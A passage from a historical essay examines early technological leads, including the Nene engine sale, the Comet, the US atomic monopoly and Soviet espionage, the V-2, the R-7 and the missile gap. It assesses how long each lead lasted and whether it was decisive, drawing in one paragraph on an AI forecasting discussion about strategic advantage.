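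Low estimated that Britain had been about five years ahead in 1946, and that by 1949 the gap in this type of engine was three years or less. Low's superior, Duncan Sandys, estimated that the sale had shortened the lead by about two years. Both were Conservatives attacking a decision by the previous Labour government, so their estimates should be treated with some caution. Labour members replied that the real secret was manufacturing know-how, which a buyer did not get with the engine. One of them said in 1951 that the Ministry of Supply's experts had thought the Soviets could learn nothing new from the Nene.

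Captured MiG-15 parts undermined that defence. The air ministry's spokesman reported in Hansard (1951) that they came from copies of the Nene, some of them developed to give more thrust. The Soviets would certainly have built good engines eventually. In May 1954 they flew large jet bombers over Moscow with engines that were not derived from the Nene and seemed more powerful than Britain's latest. But the sale gave them good engines sooner, which mattered because the Korean War began in 1950. If Sandys's estimate of two years is right, the MiG-15 would otherwise have reached Soviet squadrons in late 1951, a year after it actually appeared over Korea.

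### The MiG-15 and the F-86

Soviet pilots flying MiG-15s first fought American aircraft over Korea on 1 November 1950. The new fighter outclassed everything the United States had in the region. It was 100 miles an hour faster in level flight than the F-80C, an early American jet, and deadly to the B-29, a large piston-engined bomber.

The United States responded with the F-86 Sabre, another swept-wing jet. Sabres flew their first combat patrol in Korea on 17 December 1950, less than seven weeks after the MiG appeared. The US Air Force could deploy the Sabre this quickly because it was already in service at home and only had to be shipped across the Pacific. The MiG's lead was therefore local, since the United States had an equivalent aircraft elsewhere.

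The MiG and the Sabre were closely matched. The MiG climbed better, flew higher and had heavier guns. The Sabre was faster in level flight and had a better gunsight. The American pilot Robinson Risner, who shot down eight MiGs, told a Soviet veteran decades later that the MiGs were untouchable if they stayed high enough. "But if we got you below 20,000 feet," he said, "we'd eat your lunch." Risner recalled counting more than 120 MiGs overhead on one flight, when the Americans had no more than 75 Sabres in all of Korea.

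The kill ratio between the MiG and the Sabre remains unsettled. During the war, the US Air Force counted about 790 MiGs shot down for fewer than 80 Sabres lost, or ten to one. Soviet pilots' claims, taken at face value, put the MiG ahead. Later researchers who compared claims with each side's loss records have mostly found a much smaller American advantage, in some cases around two to one. Pilots on all sides overclaim in good faith, because two may fire at the same aircraft and each claim it, or a smoking aircraft may get home. On 18 March 1945, for example, Me 262 pilots claimed 12 American bombers, but Price could find only eight in American records.

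The aircraft were so evenly matched that they cannot alone explain even the lowest of these American ratios. Smithsonian magazine suggests that the Americans also had better training and command. The MiGs forced the B-29s to fly their raids at night from late 1951, but they never won control of the air over the front line, and the war ended in 1953 close to where it had started. The Nene sale made the air war over Korea harder for the United States and its allies but did not decide it.

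### The Comet

On 3 May 1952 the British airline BOAC opened the world's first jet passenger service with the de Havilland Comet. The aircraft cut the London to Johannesburg journey from 36 hours to 23 and flew above most bad weather. American manufacturers did not expect their own jets to carry passengers before 1957, so de Havilland had a lead of at least five years. Airlines from several countries wanted to buy the Comet.

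After the Soviet Union copied the British Nene engine, the United States tried to restrict Britain's foreign sales of the Comet jet airliner. Later Comets had a new engine, the Rolls-Royce Avon, and American officials feared that Soviet agents would get hold of one through a careless foreign airline. The British offered safeguards, such as doing all maintenance on British territory for the engine's first 18 months. The American negotiator admitted privately that the American aircraft industry, which stood to gain from any delay, was also applying pressure. Churchill's cabinet decided to go ahead with the sales anyway.

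By then Comets had begun to break up in the air. One came apart after leaving Calcutta in 1953, killing 43 people. Another fell into the sea after taking off from Rome on 10 January 1954, killing 35, and a third crashed that April, killing 21. The British government grounded the fleet.

Metal fatigue caused the Comet crashes. A jet airliner pressurizes its cabin on every flight to keep passengers comfortable at high altitude, then releases the pressure, and each cycle strains the metal a little. Investigators put a whole Comet fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it to imitate flights. It split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, starting at the corner of a window opening. Engineers knew about fatigue, but no airline had flown so high, so often, with so much pressure in the cabin, and de Havilland's tests had not revealed the weakness.

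De Havilland lost its lead because its jet airliner was the first in daily service, so the company was the first to find out what was wrong with such an aircraft. Unlike Messerschmitt, it had enough aircraft in service to use its lead, and no government had sold its designs to a rival, as had happened to Rolls-Royce. More secrecy would not have helped, and a faster start would only have made the accidents happen sooner.

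The findings of the Comet inquiry were public, and Boeing and Douglas could use them without having lost a jet airliner themselves. Boeing's 707 had a thicker skin than the Comet and metal straps that stopped a crack from spreading. It is uncertain how much of this came from the inquiry, because Boeing's prototype flew in July 1954, before the inquiry reported, and Boeing's engineers were already worried about fatigue. Manufacturers did at least learn from the investigation how to test a pressurised cabin to destruction on the ground.

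A strengthened Comet entered service in October 1958, four and a half years after the grounding. The larger, faster 707 began carrying passengers the same month. According to a National Academies study of the aircraft industry, it usually takes three and a half to four and a half years to go from deciding to build an airliner to delivering the first one, so the grounding gave de Havilland's competitors time for a complete development programme.

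## The American atomic monopoly and the stolen designs: a case history

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, in which a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium and releases more neutrons, which split further nuclei. If enough of the material is packed together, this chain reaction causes an explosion in about a millionth of a second. The Manhattan Project, which General Leslie Groves of the US Army ran with British and Canadian help, tested the first such bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. American aircraft dropped bombs of this kind on Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949.

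The American lead therefore lasted four years and six weeks. It was also much bigger than a lead in radar or jet engines. American Scientist (2010) puts the Hiroshima bomb's power at two to three thousand times that of the same weight of chemical explosive.

### Bombs, aircraft and assembly teams

On 30 July 1945, Groves forecast production of three bombs in August, five in November and seven in December, according to *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*. At the December rate, the United States would have had about a hundred bombs by the end of 1946, but it had only nine.

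Production slumped after Japan surrendered. *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002) reports that many scientists went home and that technical trouble threatened to close at least part of the Hanford plant, which made the plutonium. At the start of 1947 the army handed the bomb factories to the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission, after months of argument about who should keep what. Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, also recalled a reluctance to stockpile a bomb that everyone knew was inefficient.

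The bombs in the stockpile were stored as parts, and about 39 men needed two days to assemble one. Most of the wartime experts had left, so from the autumn of 1946 army engineers at Sandia Base in New Mexico had to teach themselves, largely from manuals. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's official history, *Defense's Nuclear Agency 1947-1997*, recounts that trainees once tried to free some stuck blocks of high explosive with petrol. An expert from the Los Alamos bomb laboratory saw what they were doing and immediately evacuated the building. By June 1947 every officer had taken part in at least three assembly operations, but the unit had not yet held a real trial assembly or a joint exercise with the air force.

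The bomb totals below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The aircraft numbers for 1945 and 1946 come from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, those for 1947 from Jacob Battle, and those for 1948 from the historian David Rosenberg. The January 1949 numbers come from the website Weapons and Warfare and are less certain. The 1950 numbers come from a 1950 briefing by Strategic Air Command, the air force's long-range bomber command.

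| Year | Bombs | Aircraft able to carry them | Assembly teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 46 | Wartime specialists, soon dispersed |
| 1946 | 9 | 23 (end of year) | First army teams in training |
| 1947 | 13 | 22 | Still in training |
| 1948 | 50 | about 30 (mid-year) | Six by the following January |
| 1949 | 170 | over 120 (January) | 6 (January) |
| 1950 | 299 | 256 (April) | 6 (April) |

The early totals are probably too high. In April 1947 there seem to have been parts for only seven bombs, none of them assembled. When President Harry Truman learned the true state of the stockpile that year, he "looked grim and gray", according to a witness quoted in American Diplomacy. The Department of Energy does not say which month its totals refer to, so there may have been fewer than 170 bombs on the day of the Soviet test.

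The shortage was partly a matter of choice. In *Building a Strategic Air Force*, Moody (1995) dates the decision to create a strong atomic striking force to the end of 1947, more than halfway through the monopoly. Tight budgets then slowed the work.

### What the bombs could have done to the Soviet Union

American planners wanted far more bombs than they had. In September 1945 the air force asked for at least 123 and ideally 466, which Groves thought excessive. Early in 1946, planners assumed that 196 bombs would be available for 20 Soviet cities, because they had no access to the stockpile figures. Stalin was better informed. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, he knew from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and perhaps from others, that the Americans had few bombs.

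Trojan, the war plan of early 1949, called for 133 bombs on 70 cities, with eight for Moscow and seven for Leningrad. That May, a committee of two officers from each service assessed the attack's likely effects, assuming every bomb reached its target. Its report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice et al., 1949), predicted that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, though not permanently. It also predicted that the loss of oil refineries would gradually cripple the Soviet armed forces.

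But the committee did not think the Soviet Union would surrender. It expected the bombing to confirm Soviet propaganda in most people's eyes and make them more willing to fight. It also thought Soviet troops would still be able to advance quickly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East. The officers on the committee still called the bomb the only means of rapidly inflicting serious damage on the Soviet war effort, and urged the government to prepare to deliver as many as possible. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, broadly agreed, but regarded the conclusions about morale as only informed opinion.

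The assumption that every bomb would arrive was very optimistic. Early planners had expected to lose up to 35 per cent of the bombers. In exercises in January 1949, crews making a first radar run at an American city missed by about 5,000 feet on average, roughly the bomb's lethal radius. If 35 per cent of the 50 bombs of 1948 had been lost with their bombers, and half the rest had fallen closer than the average miss, then very roughly 32 would have been dropped and 16 would have landed within lethal range of their aiming points. A bomb that fell farther away would still have wrecked part of a city.

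The force was improving quickly by the time the monopoly ended, but it still had serious weaknesses in April 1950. Strategic Air Command planned to fly bombers and assembly teams to Britain and attack on the sixth day, with 70 bombs for 32 targets. It hoped to strike 123 cities within 30 to 40 days if the British bases survived, but had adequate target information for only 60 of the cities. It had no long-range fighter escorts, its jamming was about 35 per cent effective, and three of its eight British airfields had runways that were too short.

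How long the monopoly was usable therefore depends on the opponent. Two bombs may have been enough against Japan. If a war with the Soviet Union required the 133 bombs in the Trojan plan, the United States reached that number only in 1949, at about the time of the Soviet test, so the usable period was close to zero.

### What the spies passed on

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist, came to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944. He worked on the plutonium bomb, the more difficult of the two American designs. The uranium bomb was a gun that fired one piece of uranium into another. Plutonium from a reactor gives off so many stray neutrons that, in a gun, the chain reaction would start before the pieces had come together and the bomb would fizzle. The Americans instead used implosion, in which shaped blocks of high explosive, known as lenses, surrounded a ball of plutonium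 and squeezed it evenly from all sides until it was dense enough to explode.

In June 1945, about six weeks before the first test, Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb, including its main parts and dimensions. He later passed on American production figures for uranium and plutonium. Theodore Hall, a young physicist who did not know Fuchs was a spy, also reported on implosion. David Greenglass, a machinist, supplied rough sketches of moulds for the lenses. Having several sources was useful because Lavrenty Beria, the security chief who ran the Soviet project, suspected the Americans might be feeding it false information.

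The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, with a similar yield of about 20 kilotons, equivalent to 20,000 tons of TNT. Soviet physicists had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, but their leaders wanted one that was sure to work. The Soviets tested the lighter design in September 1951. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* gives its yield as 38 kilotons.

### What theft could not supply

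Soviet scientists had the American design four years before they had a bomb. They lacked plutonium, which they had to make in reactors fuelled with uranium. Groves had quietly bought up 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, mostly from the Belgian Congo, and Gordin judges that this significantly hampered the Soviet project. Soviet troops found about a hundred tons of uranium compounds in Germany in 1945, and the Soviet government then opened mines in Central Asia and Eastern Europe. The first large production reactor started up only in June 1948, about a year before there was enough plutonium for a bomb.

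Building this industry so soon after the war was extremely expensive for a ruined country. But as Gordin points out, Stalin could impose the cost on a poor population without fear of unrest. He could also strip factories from Central and Eastern Europe. After his arrest in 1950, Fuchs told a British official that he had not expected the Soviet Union to have the engineering and construction capacity to use his information so quickly.

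Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union vary somewhat. The US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded in 1951 that espionage had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. Another historian, Vince Houghton, gives the spies less credit, and Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues criticise him for this in *Book Review Roundtable*.

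Espionage plausibly saved the Soviet program one to three years, with the lower half of that range more likely. Plutonium was scarce, so the bomb designers had time to spare, and a stolen design could help only to the extent that they would otherwise have finished after the reactor builders. But the spies also helped the reactor builders. Early reports showed that the Americans were taking the plutonium route seriously, which spared Soviet scientists some false starts. Without espionage, the American monopoly might have lasted five to seven years.

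### How long the Americans expected to have

The Soviet test surprised nearly everyone in Washington. In September 1945, Groves told the War Department that the Soviet Union would need seven to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace, or somewhat less with a major effort. In October he told Congress that another country would take five to 20 years, and in November he told the Senate that the Soviets, working in secret, would need 15 to 20, and more likely 20.

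Scientists who had worked under Groves made more accurate estimates. Leo Szilard said six years, and Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that it would take five more years. In September 1948, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought mid-1950 was the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 the most likely. Jackson and colleagues recount that on 1 July 1949, eight weeks before the Soviet test, the agency said the Soviet Union could not build a bomb before mid-1951.

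Groves had access to more secret information than the scientists, but his forecast of when the Soviet Union would build a bomb was worse. He knew about the uranium shortage, had a low opinion of Soviet engineers and seems to have taken no account of the spies. Gordin argues that Groves correctly identified the obstacles but underestimated what Stalin would do to overcome them. The scientists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and knew how good they were, but their better forecast was partly luck, because physics was not what delayed the Soviet project.

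Forecasters also agreed less than they appeared to. When they predicted "five years", some meant a first Soviet test and others meant a stockpile, or aircraft that could reach the United States. People who had said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1948. Better information was hard to get because the CIA had no agents inside the Soviet Union. The Americans learned of the first Soviet test only when their aircraft picked up radioactive dust from it.

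These forecasts affected the value of the lead, because a government that expected to be the only one with the bomb until the 1960s had little reason to hurry to build more bombs or decide what to do with them.

### Japan's surrender

The bomb was most plausibly decisive in the war against Japan. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan two days after Hiroshima, and its troops entered Japanese-held Manchuria on 9 August, the day of the Nagasaki bombing. That night Emperor Hirohito told the divided government to accept defeat, and on 15 August he announced the surrender.

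The two shocks came only days apart, so their effects are very hard to separate. Hirohito mentioned a cruel new bomb in his broadcast to the nation, but in his message to the armed forces two days later he mentioned the Soviet attack and left out the bomb. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argues that the Soviet attack mattered more, because Japanese leaders had hoped Moscow would help them negotiate better terms. Others, including Sadao Asada and Richard Frank, argue that the bomb mattered more. In their view, the bomb allowed the emperor and his civilian advisers to overrule the army without blaming it for losing.

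The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 even without the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack or an invasion. Later historians have doubted this, since some of the Japanese officials the Survey interviewed had expected to fight on. Japan had already lost its navy and most of its shipping by August, so the atomic bomb did not change who won. It probably ended the war weeks or months sooner, and may have made an invasion unnecessary.

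The bomb was more frightening to an enemy who did not know how many the United States had. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, an American colonel told a military conference in 1946 that the threat of more bombs had ended the war, although the Japanese did not know whether even one more existed. One more would have been ready later in August 1945. The same bluff could not work as well against Stalin, because he had Fuchs's reports.

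### Bargaining with Moscow

Some American officials hoped that the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a conference of foreign ministers in London in September 1945 with this in mind. His Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb and conceded nothing. Over the next three years the Soviet Union installed communist governments across Eastern Europe, although the Americans had the bomb throughout.

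Stalin seems to have decided that giving way would only invite more pressure. After Hiroshima he reportedly told his scientists that "the balance has been destroyed" and made a Soviet bomb the highest national priority. In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, warned Truman that there would be a secret and rather desperate arms race unless the Americans brought the Soviets into a partnership, according to American Scientist.

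The United States offered to give up its monopoly, but on terms that the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international authority control of dangerous nuclear work everywhere. Nations that broke the rules would face punishment that no great power could veto. The Americans would give up their bombs only as other countries accepted these controls. The Soviets proposed instead that everyone disarm at once, without inspections. Neither side compromised, and by the end of the year the talks had in effect failed.

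### Berlin and Western Europe

In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads and railways to the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. The Americans and British supplied more than two million people by air for almost a year. In July Truman sent about 60 B-29s to Britain. Newspapers widely described them as atomic bombers, but they were ordinary B-29s that could not carry the bomb.

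The Soviet Union lifted the Berlin blockade in May 1949, when the airlift was succeeding and a Western embargo was hurting the Soviet zone. It had never tried to shoot down the transport aircraft, perhaps partly for fear of atomic war, but Stalin had good reason to avoid even a conventional war with the United States. The atomic monopoly did not prevent the blockade, and it is uncertain how much the monopoly helped to end it.

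The monopoly had a clearer effect on the Americans themselves. Their armed forces shrank from about 12 million in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, while the Soviet army remained large enough to overrun Western Europe. According to Moody, long-range bombers were the only way the country could afford to stay strong on such tight budgets. Truman probably would not have promised to defend Western Europe in the NATO treaty of April 1949, with so few American troops there, if only the Soviets had had the bomb or if nobody had.

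It is unclear whether the monopoly kept the Soviet army out of Western Europe. American intelligence analysts often doubted that Stalin wanted a war, and if he did not, there was nothing to deter. Ten months after the Soviet test, North Korea invaded South Korea with Stalin's approval. Having the bomb may have made Stalin bolder, but the communist victory in China and the departure of American troops from South Korea could explain his decision equally well. Because no single case can settle such questions, researchers have also run statistical tests of nuclear coercion across many crises.

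### Could the monopoly have been decisive?

Some people wanted to use the lead before it ran out and argued for preventive war, which means attacking now to avoid a worse war later. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the plutonium bomb, believed that war with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union was inevitable. He is supposed to have said, "If you say today at 5 o'clock, I say why not one o'clock?" The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

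While looking for a historical comparison for AI, Paul Christiano suggested in an online discussion that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons was a decisive strategic advantage, but that a two-year lead probably would not have been. He thought the United States could probably have stopped the Soviet Union from getting the bomb but did not press its advantage. He was unsure of the history and asked to hear from people who knew it better.

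Several critics replied that the advantage was too small. The Americans had fewer than a hundred bombs as late as 1948, and their bombers were slow. They did not know where much of the Soviet atomic programme was. If they had used most of their bombs in a first attack, they would have had few left to threaten anyone with. One critic added that a lead is hard to exploit if its holder does not know how long it will last, and many Americans expected this one to last ten or twenty years.

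A defender of Christiano's view answered that the stockpile was small because the Americans had chosen not to exploit their lead. They could have had many more bombs if they had kept production at the wartime rate, and if they had also kept their air force ready, a few successful attacks on capitals and arms factories might have forced a surrender.

This answer is convincing on the number of bombs. Groves's schedule implies about a hundred by the end of 1946, although the trouble at Hanford would have reduced that. The United States had also built thousands of B-29s and could have converted more than 46 of them. The claim that a few bombs would have been enough is much weaker. Germany had killed more than 20 million Soviet citizens and occupied much of the country's industrial west without making the government surrender. Harmon's committee thought that even 133 bombs, all on target, would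 not force a surrender.

A lasting monopoly would also have required more than one victory. To be sure nobody was building a bomb, the Americans would have needed inspectors throughout the Soviet Union, and probably an occupying army. Later they would have had to do the same elsewhere. Britain tested a bomb in 1952. In 1968 the CIA still said Israel might start a weapons programme, when Israel had probably already built a bomb.

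### Reasons for not attacking

The moral objection to a preventive war was that it would have killed perhaps millions of people in a country that had been an ally in 1945 and had not attacked the United States. In April 1950 NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy, said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. That September Truman said in a broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. These were public and official positions, but there is little reason to doubt that Truman meant them.

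An attack would have been politically hard to arrange. American voters in 1945 wanted the soldiers home. Most of the bombers would have had to fly from bases in Britain and the Middle East, so other governments would have had to agree. The British had a particular reason to refuse, since Soviet retaliation could reach their cities but not American ones.

The military objection was that the Soviet army would probably have occupied much of Western Europe in response. American war planners assumed this. Under Halfmoon, the 1948 plan, Allied troops would leave the continent through French and Italian ports, and an atomic air offensive would follow, then eventually an invasion to retake the lost territory. According to American Scientist, officials discussed a strike on the Soviet nuclear programme but realised it would be only the first shot in a major war, and Truman never seriously pursued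 the idea.

It is harder to say whether von Neumann was wrong. War with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union turned out not to be inevitable, but luck may have helped keep the peace. If the chance of a full nuclear war was very high, an earlier and smaller war might have killed fewer people. Nobody knows what the chance was, and it would have been monstrous to kill millions of people based on a guess.

Given the stockpile the United States actually built, its monopoly did not decide the lasting balance of power. A much larger stockpile might have been decisive in a war with the Soviet Union, though Europe would have suffered terribly. The United States would have had to start preparing for that in the autumn of 1945, when most Americans thought the fighting was over.

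### The hydrogen bomb and the 1950s

The United States responded to the Soviet test by seeking another lead. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to heat and compress light elements until their nuclei fuse, which can release hundreds of times as much energy. Truman decided to go ahead on 31 January 1950 (Hewlett and Duncan, *Atomic Shield*). On 1 November 1952 the Americans exploded a device that yielded about ten megatons, equivalent to ten million tons of TNT. The device was the size of a small building, so no aircraft could have carried it.

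This lead lasted either nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet bomb counts as an equivalent. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that an aircraft could carry and that got part of its energy from fusion, but it yielded only 0.4 megatons, and Soviet engineers could not scale up its design very far. In November 1955 the Soviets dropped a true hydrogen bomb of 1.6 megatons. Fuchs had passed them early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, but those ideas did not work, so they cannot have saved the Soviets much time.

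The Americans had hydrogen bombs ready for use in 1954, so by the longer definition they had a usable period of a year or more. The Department of Energy puts the total explosive power of their stockpile at 73 megatons in 1953, 339 in 1954 and 2,880 in 1955. In September 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower wondered in a private memo whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment. By the end of 1954 he had approved a policy that rejected preventive war.

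American numerical superiority lasted much longer than either monopoly. In 1955 the United States had 2,422 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union, by later estimates, had about 200. In 1960 the figures were 18,638 and about 1,600. Curtis LeMay, who ran Strategic Air Command for most of the 1950s, later said that for a time the command could have defeated the Soviet Union with losses no heavier than those from ordinary flying accidents. If he was right, the United States was far better placed to win a nuclear war several years after its monopoly ended than at any time during it.

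But by then the Soviet Union could destroy cities in Western Europe, and it would soon be able to destroy American cities too. In *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, Norris (2013) observes that the Soviets eventually matched each American advance in nuclear weapons, from the hydrogen bomb to more accurate missiles, and that the United States could neither keep its superiority nor use it.

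## Early leads in long-range missiles: a case history

A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first minutes of flight and then coasts to its target along an arc. It comes down faster than sound, and no defence of the 1940s or 1950s could stop it. Germany was the only country to fire such missiles in the Second World War. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first one that could fly between continents, more than a year before an American missile flew as far.

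### The V-2

The German V-2 was a 14-metre-tall rocket that burned alcohol and liquid oxygen. It carried a warhead of about a ton some 200 miles (320 kilometres) in five minutes. It first flew successfully in October 1942, and army crews began firing it at Paris and London on 8 September 1944. Kloeppel (1997), in *The Military Utility of German Rocketry During World War II*, counts about 3,200 launches by the following March, half of them aimed at the Belgian port of Antwerp.

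Walter Dornberger, the artillery officer who ran the V-2 programme, wanted half the rockets to land within about half a mile of the target. But crews could reliably hit only an area about nine miles across, so nothing smaller than a large city was worth aiming at. When the Allies captured a bridge over the Rhine at Remagen, the Germans fired 11 V-2s at it and all missed, one by 40 miles.

The attacks killed a little over 5,000 people, or fewer than two per rocket. A single hit on an Antwerp cinema killed 561 of them, according to Smithsonian magazine.

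More people died building the V-2 than were killed by its use as a weapon. After British bombers hit the Peenemünde research centre in August 1943, Hitler moved production into tunnels near Nordhausen, and the SS brought in concentration camp prisoners to enlarge them. The prisoners slept underground, in the dust from the blasting. About 3,000 died by the end of the first winter, and the SS sent another 3,000 who were sick or dying to other camps, where they died. The historian Michael Neufeld (2020), in *“Wonder Weapons” and Slave Labor*, attributes at least 10,000 deaths in these camps to the V-2. He thinks up to 10,000 more prisoners may have died at other sites, but nobody has tried to count them.

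Kloeppel puts the cost of each V-2 at 121,000 marks, 24 times that of a V-1, the small pilotless jet that Germany fired at the same cities with a similar warhead. Kloeppel's total for both programmes, four billion dollars, is probably too high, because it seems to be based on a rate of one mark to the dollar, when the official rate was about two and a half.

The whole V-2 campaign delivered about 3,200 tons of warheads. American B-17s carried about two tons each on raids against V-1 launch sites, so they could have delivered as much in 1,600 flights. A British wartime study found that even the ageing Heinkel 111 bomber was cheaper than the V-2, more accurate and able to carry more. But the Heinkel was much easier to shoot down, and by 1944 few German bombers could get through to London.

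Kloeppel also reports that the resources used for the two weapons could have built 24,000 fighters. Germany could not have flown that many, because it was already short of fuel and pilots for its Me 262 jets.

### No defence, and little effect

British defences against the V-1 improved quickly. In July 1944 the army moved its anti-aircraft guns to the coast, with radar to aim them and shells that exploded when they came near a target. The defenders shot down 43 per cent of incoming V-1s in the first week after the move and 83 per cent by September.

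Nothing comparable worked against the V-2. A machine-gunner in an American bomber reportedly hit one that passed through his formation, but nobody did it again. Allied aircraft searched for the mobile launch crews with little success. As a result, the Allies diverted fewer forces against the V-2 than against the V-1, as Neufeld observes in *The Myth of the German “Wonder Weapons”* (2020).

Germany was able to use the V-2 for more than six months, and stopped only because it was losing the war on the ground. The lead was not decisive because the weapon could not do enough to change the war's outcome. Neufeld argues that the V-2 came too early, rather than too late as is popularly believed, because no one yet had the accurate guidance or the nuclear warheads that would have made it worth its cost.

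Allied leaders had worried that missiles might disrupt the preparations for the Normandy landings. Earlier missile attacks would have caused more deaths and perhaps more panic, but a calculation by Churchill, which Kloeppel quotes, suggests the damage would have been spread thinly. Even 120 missiles a day, with none shot down, would have put only two or three one-ton bombs a week on each square mile.

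### What the victors took

In May 1945 American soldiers removed parts for about a hundred V-2s from the Nordhausen tunnels, which were about to become part of the Soviet zone. The United States also recruited Wernher von Braun, the rocket's chief engineer, and many of his staff. American officials kept quiet about the recruits' connection with the slave labour at Nordhausen. The Soviet Union took about 400 German specialists, along with missiles and equipment, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of CIA studies and documents on the Soviet missile programme.

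The General Electric Company prepared the captured rockets at the White Sands range in New Mexico, and the Germans assisted, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The First Launch of a V-2 Rocket From America*. Both countries already had their own rocket engineers, but Neufeld estimated in a 2019 interview for the National WWII Museum, *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program*, that the V-2 brought forward the intercontinental missile and the space rocket by as much as a decade. If so, the countries that defeated Germany benefited far more from its lead than Germany did.

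### The R-7 and Sputnik

The Soviet R-7 was the first intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM. Its designers were working in the early 1950s, when hydrogen bombs were still very heavy. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they had to redesign the missile completely to carry a three-ton warhead, and its launch weight rose from 170 to 280 tons.

The first R-7 caught fire and crashed in May 1957, and the second broke up after half a minute. On 21 August another flew to the Kamchatka peninsula on the Pacific, but its warhead disintegrated about ten kilometres above the ground. Moscow announced within a week that it had an intercontinental missile. On 4 October another R-7 put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. No R-7 warhead reached its target area intact until 29 March 1958, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *The R-7 intercontinental ballistic missile*.

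The American equivalent, the Atlas, first flew its full range in November 1958. The Soviet lead was about 15 months if it began with the August 1957 flight, and eight months if it began with the first intact warhead. The lead never gave the Soviet Union a period as the only country with long-range missiles in service, because the first Atlas missiles entered service in the autumn of 1959 and the first R-7 sites went on alert that December.

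### Why the R-7 was a poor weapon

The R-7 burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which boils at minus 183 degrees Celsius, so crews could not keep a missile fuelled for long. The Federation of American Scientists says a launch normally took about ten hours to prepare. A fuelled missile could stand ready to fire within ten minutes, but only for about an hour. RussianSpaceWeb gives a preparation time of two hours, while Air Power Australia's *RVSN Analysis* says nearly a day. Even two hours would have been a serious weakness, because American bombers might have arrived before the missile was launched.

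The launch sites were large, expensive, impossible to move and unprotected against a nearby nuclear explosion. The original R-7 could not reach the United States from most of the Soviet Union. The military chose a remote site at Plesetsk, in the northern forest, and planned at least three more bases that it never built. By mid-1961 it had two working pads at Plesetsk and two at the test range in Kazakhstan. Two more pads at Plesetsk became operational in July, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *History of the R-7 launch facilities in Plesetsk*.

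Soviet leaders seem to have decided in about 1958 to build only a few R-7s and wait for a smaller missile whose fuel could be stored. This was sensible, but a prototype of the new missile exploded on its pad in October 1960, killing the head of the Soviet missile forces and many others.

### The missile gap

American intelligence did not know about this decision. In December 1957, two months after Sputnik, it forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Later forecasts were lower but still much too high. The table compares the forecasts with the number of launchers that analysts later established. The September 1961 figures come from the State Department's text of *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), and the rest come from a CIA history that Bird and Bird reprint.

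| Date | Forecast of February 1960 | Air Force forecast, same month | Forecast of June 1961 | Estimate of September 1961 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 10–25 (in September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | – | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 75–125 | 91 |

The forecast for mid-1961 was thus at least 35 times too high. Politicians and newspapers compared such numbers with American plans and concluded that the United States was falling behind. John Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign.

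The CIA reviewed its mistake in a 1968 study, which appears in *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (CIA, 1970). Its analysts had seen a powerful, reliable rocket in tests and assumed that the Soviets would want many of them. They found no launch sites outside the test range, but they could see so little of the country that they couldn't rule them out. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but forecast fewer Soviet ICBMs, and were more accurate, so the CIA's assumptions must have contributed to its mistake along with the lack of evidence.

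The armed services' interests probably influenced their estimates too. The US Air Force, which stood to get more bombers and missiles if the threat was large, gave the highest figures. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. In June 1961 they said that the Soviets had only "a few", which was nearly right.

To disprove the missile gap, the Americans had to show that missiles were absent from a very large country. U-2 spy planes took excellent photographs but covered too little ground, and their flights over the Soviet Union stopped after the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. That August, after more than a dozen failures, the CORONA satellite program returned its first film. That mission produced more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights over the country combined, though in less detail.

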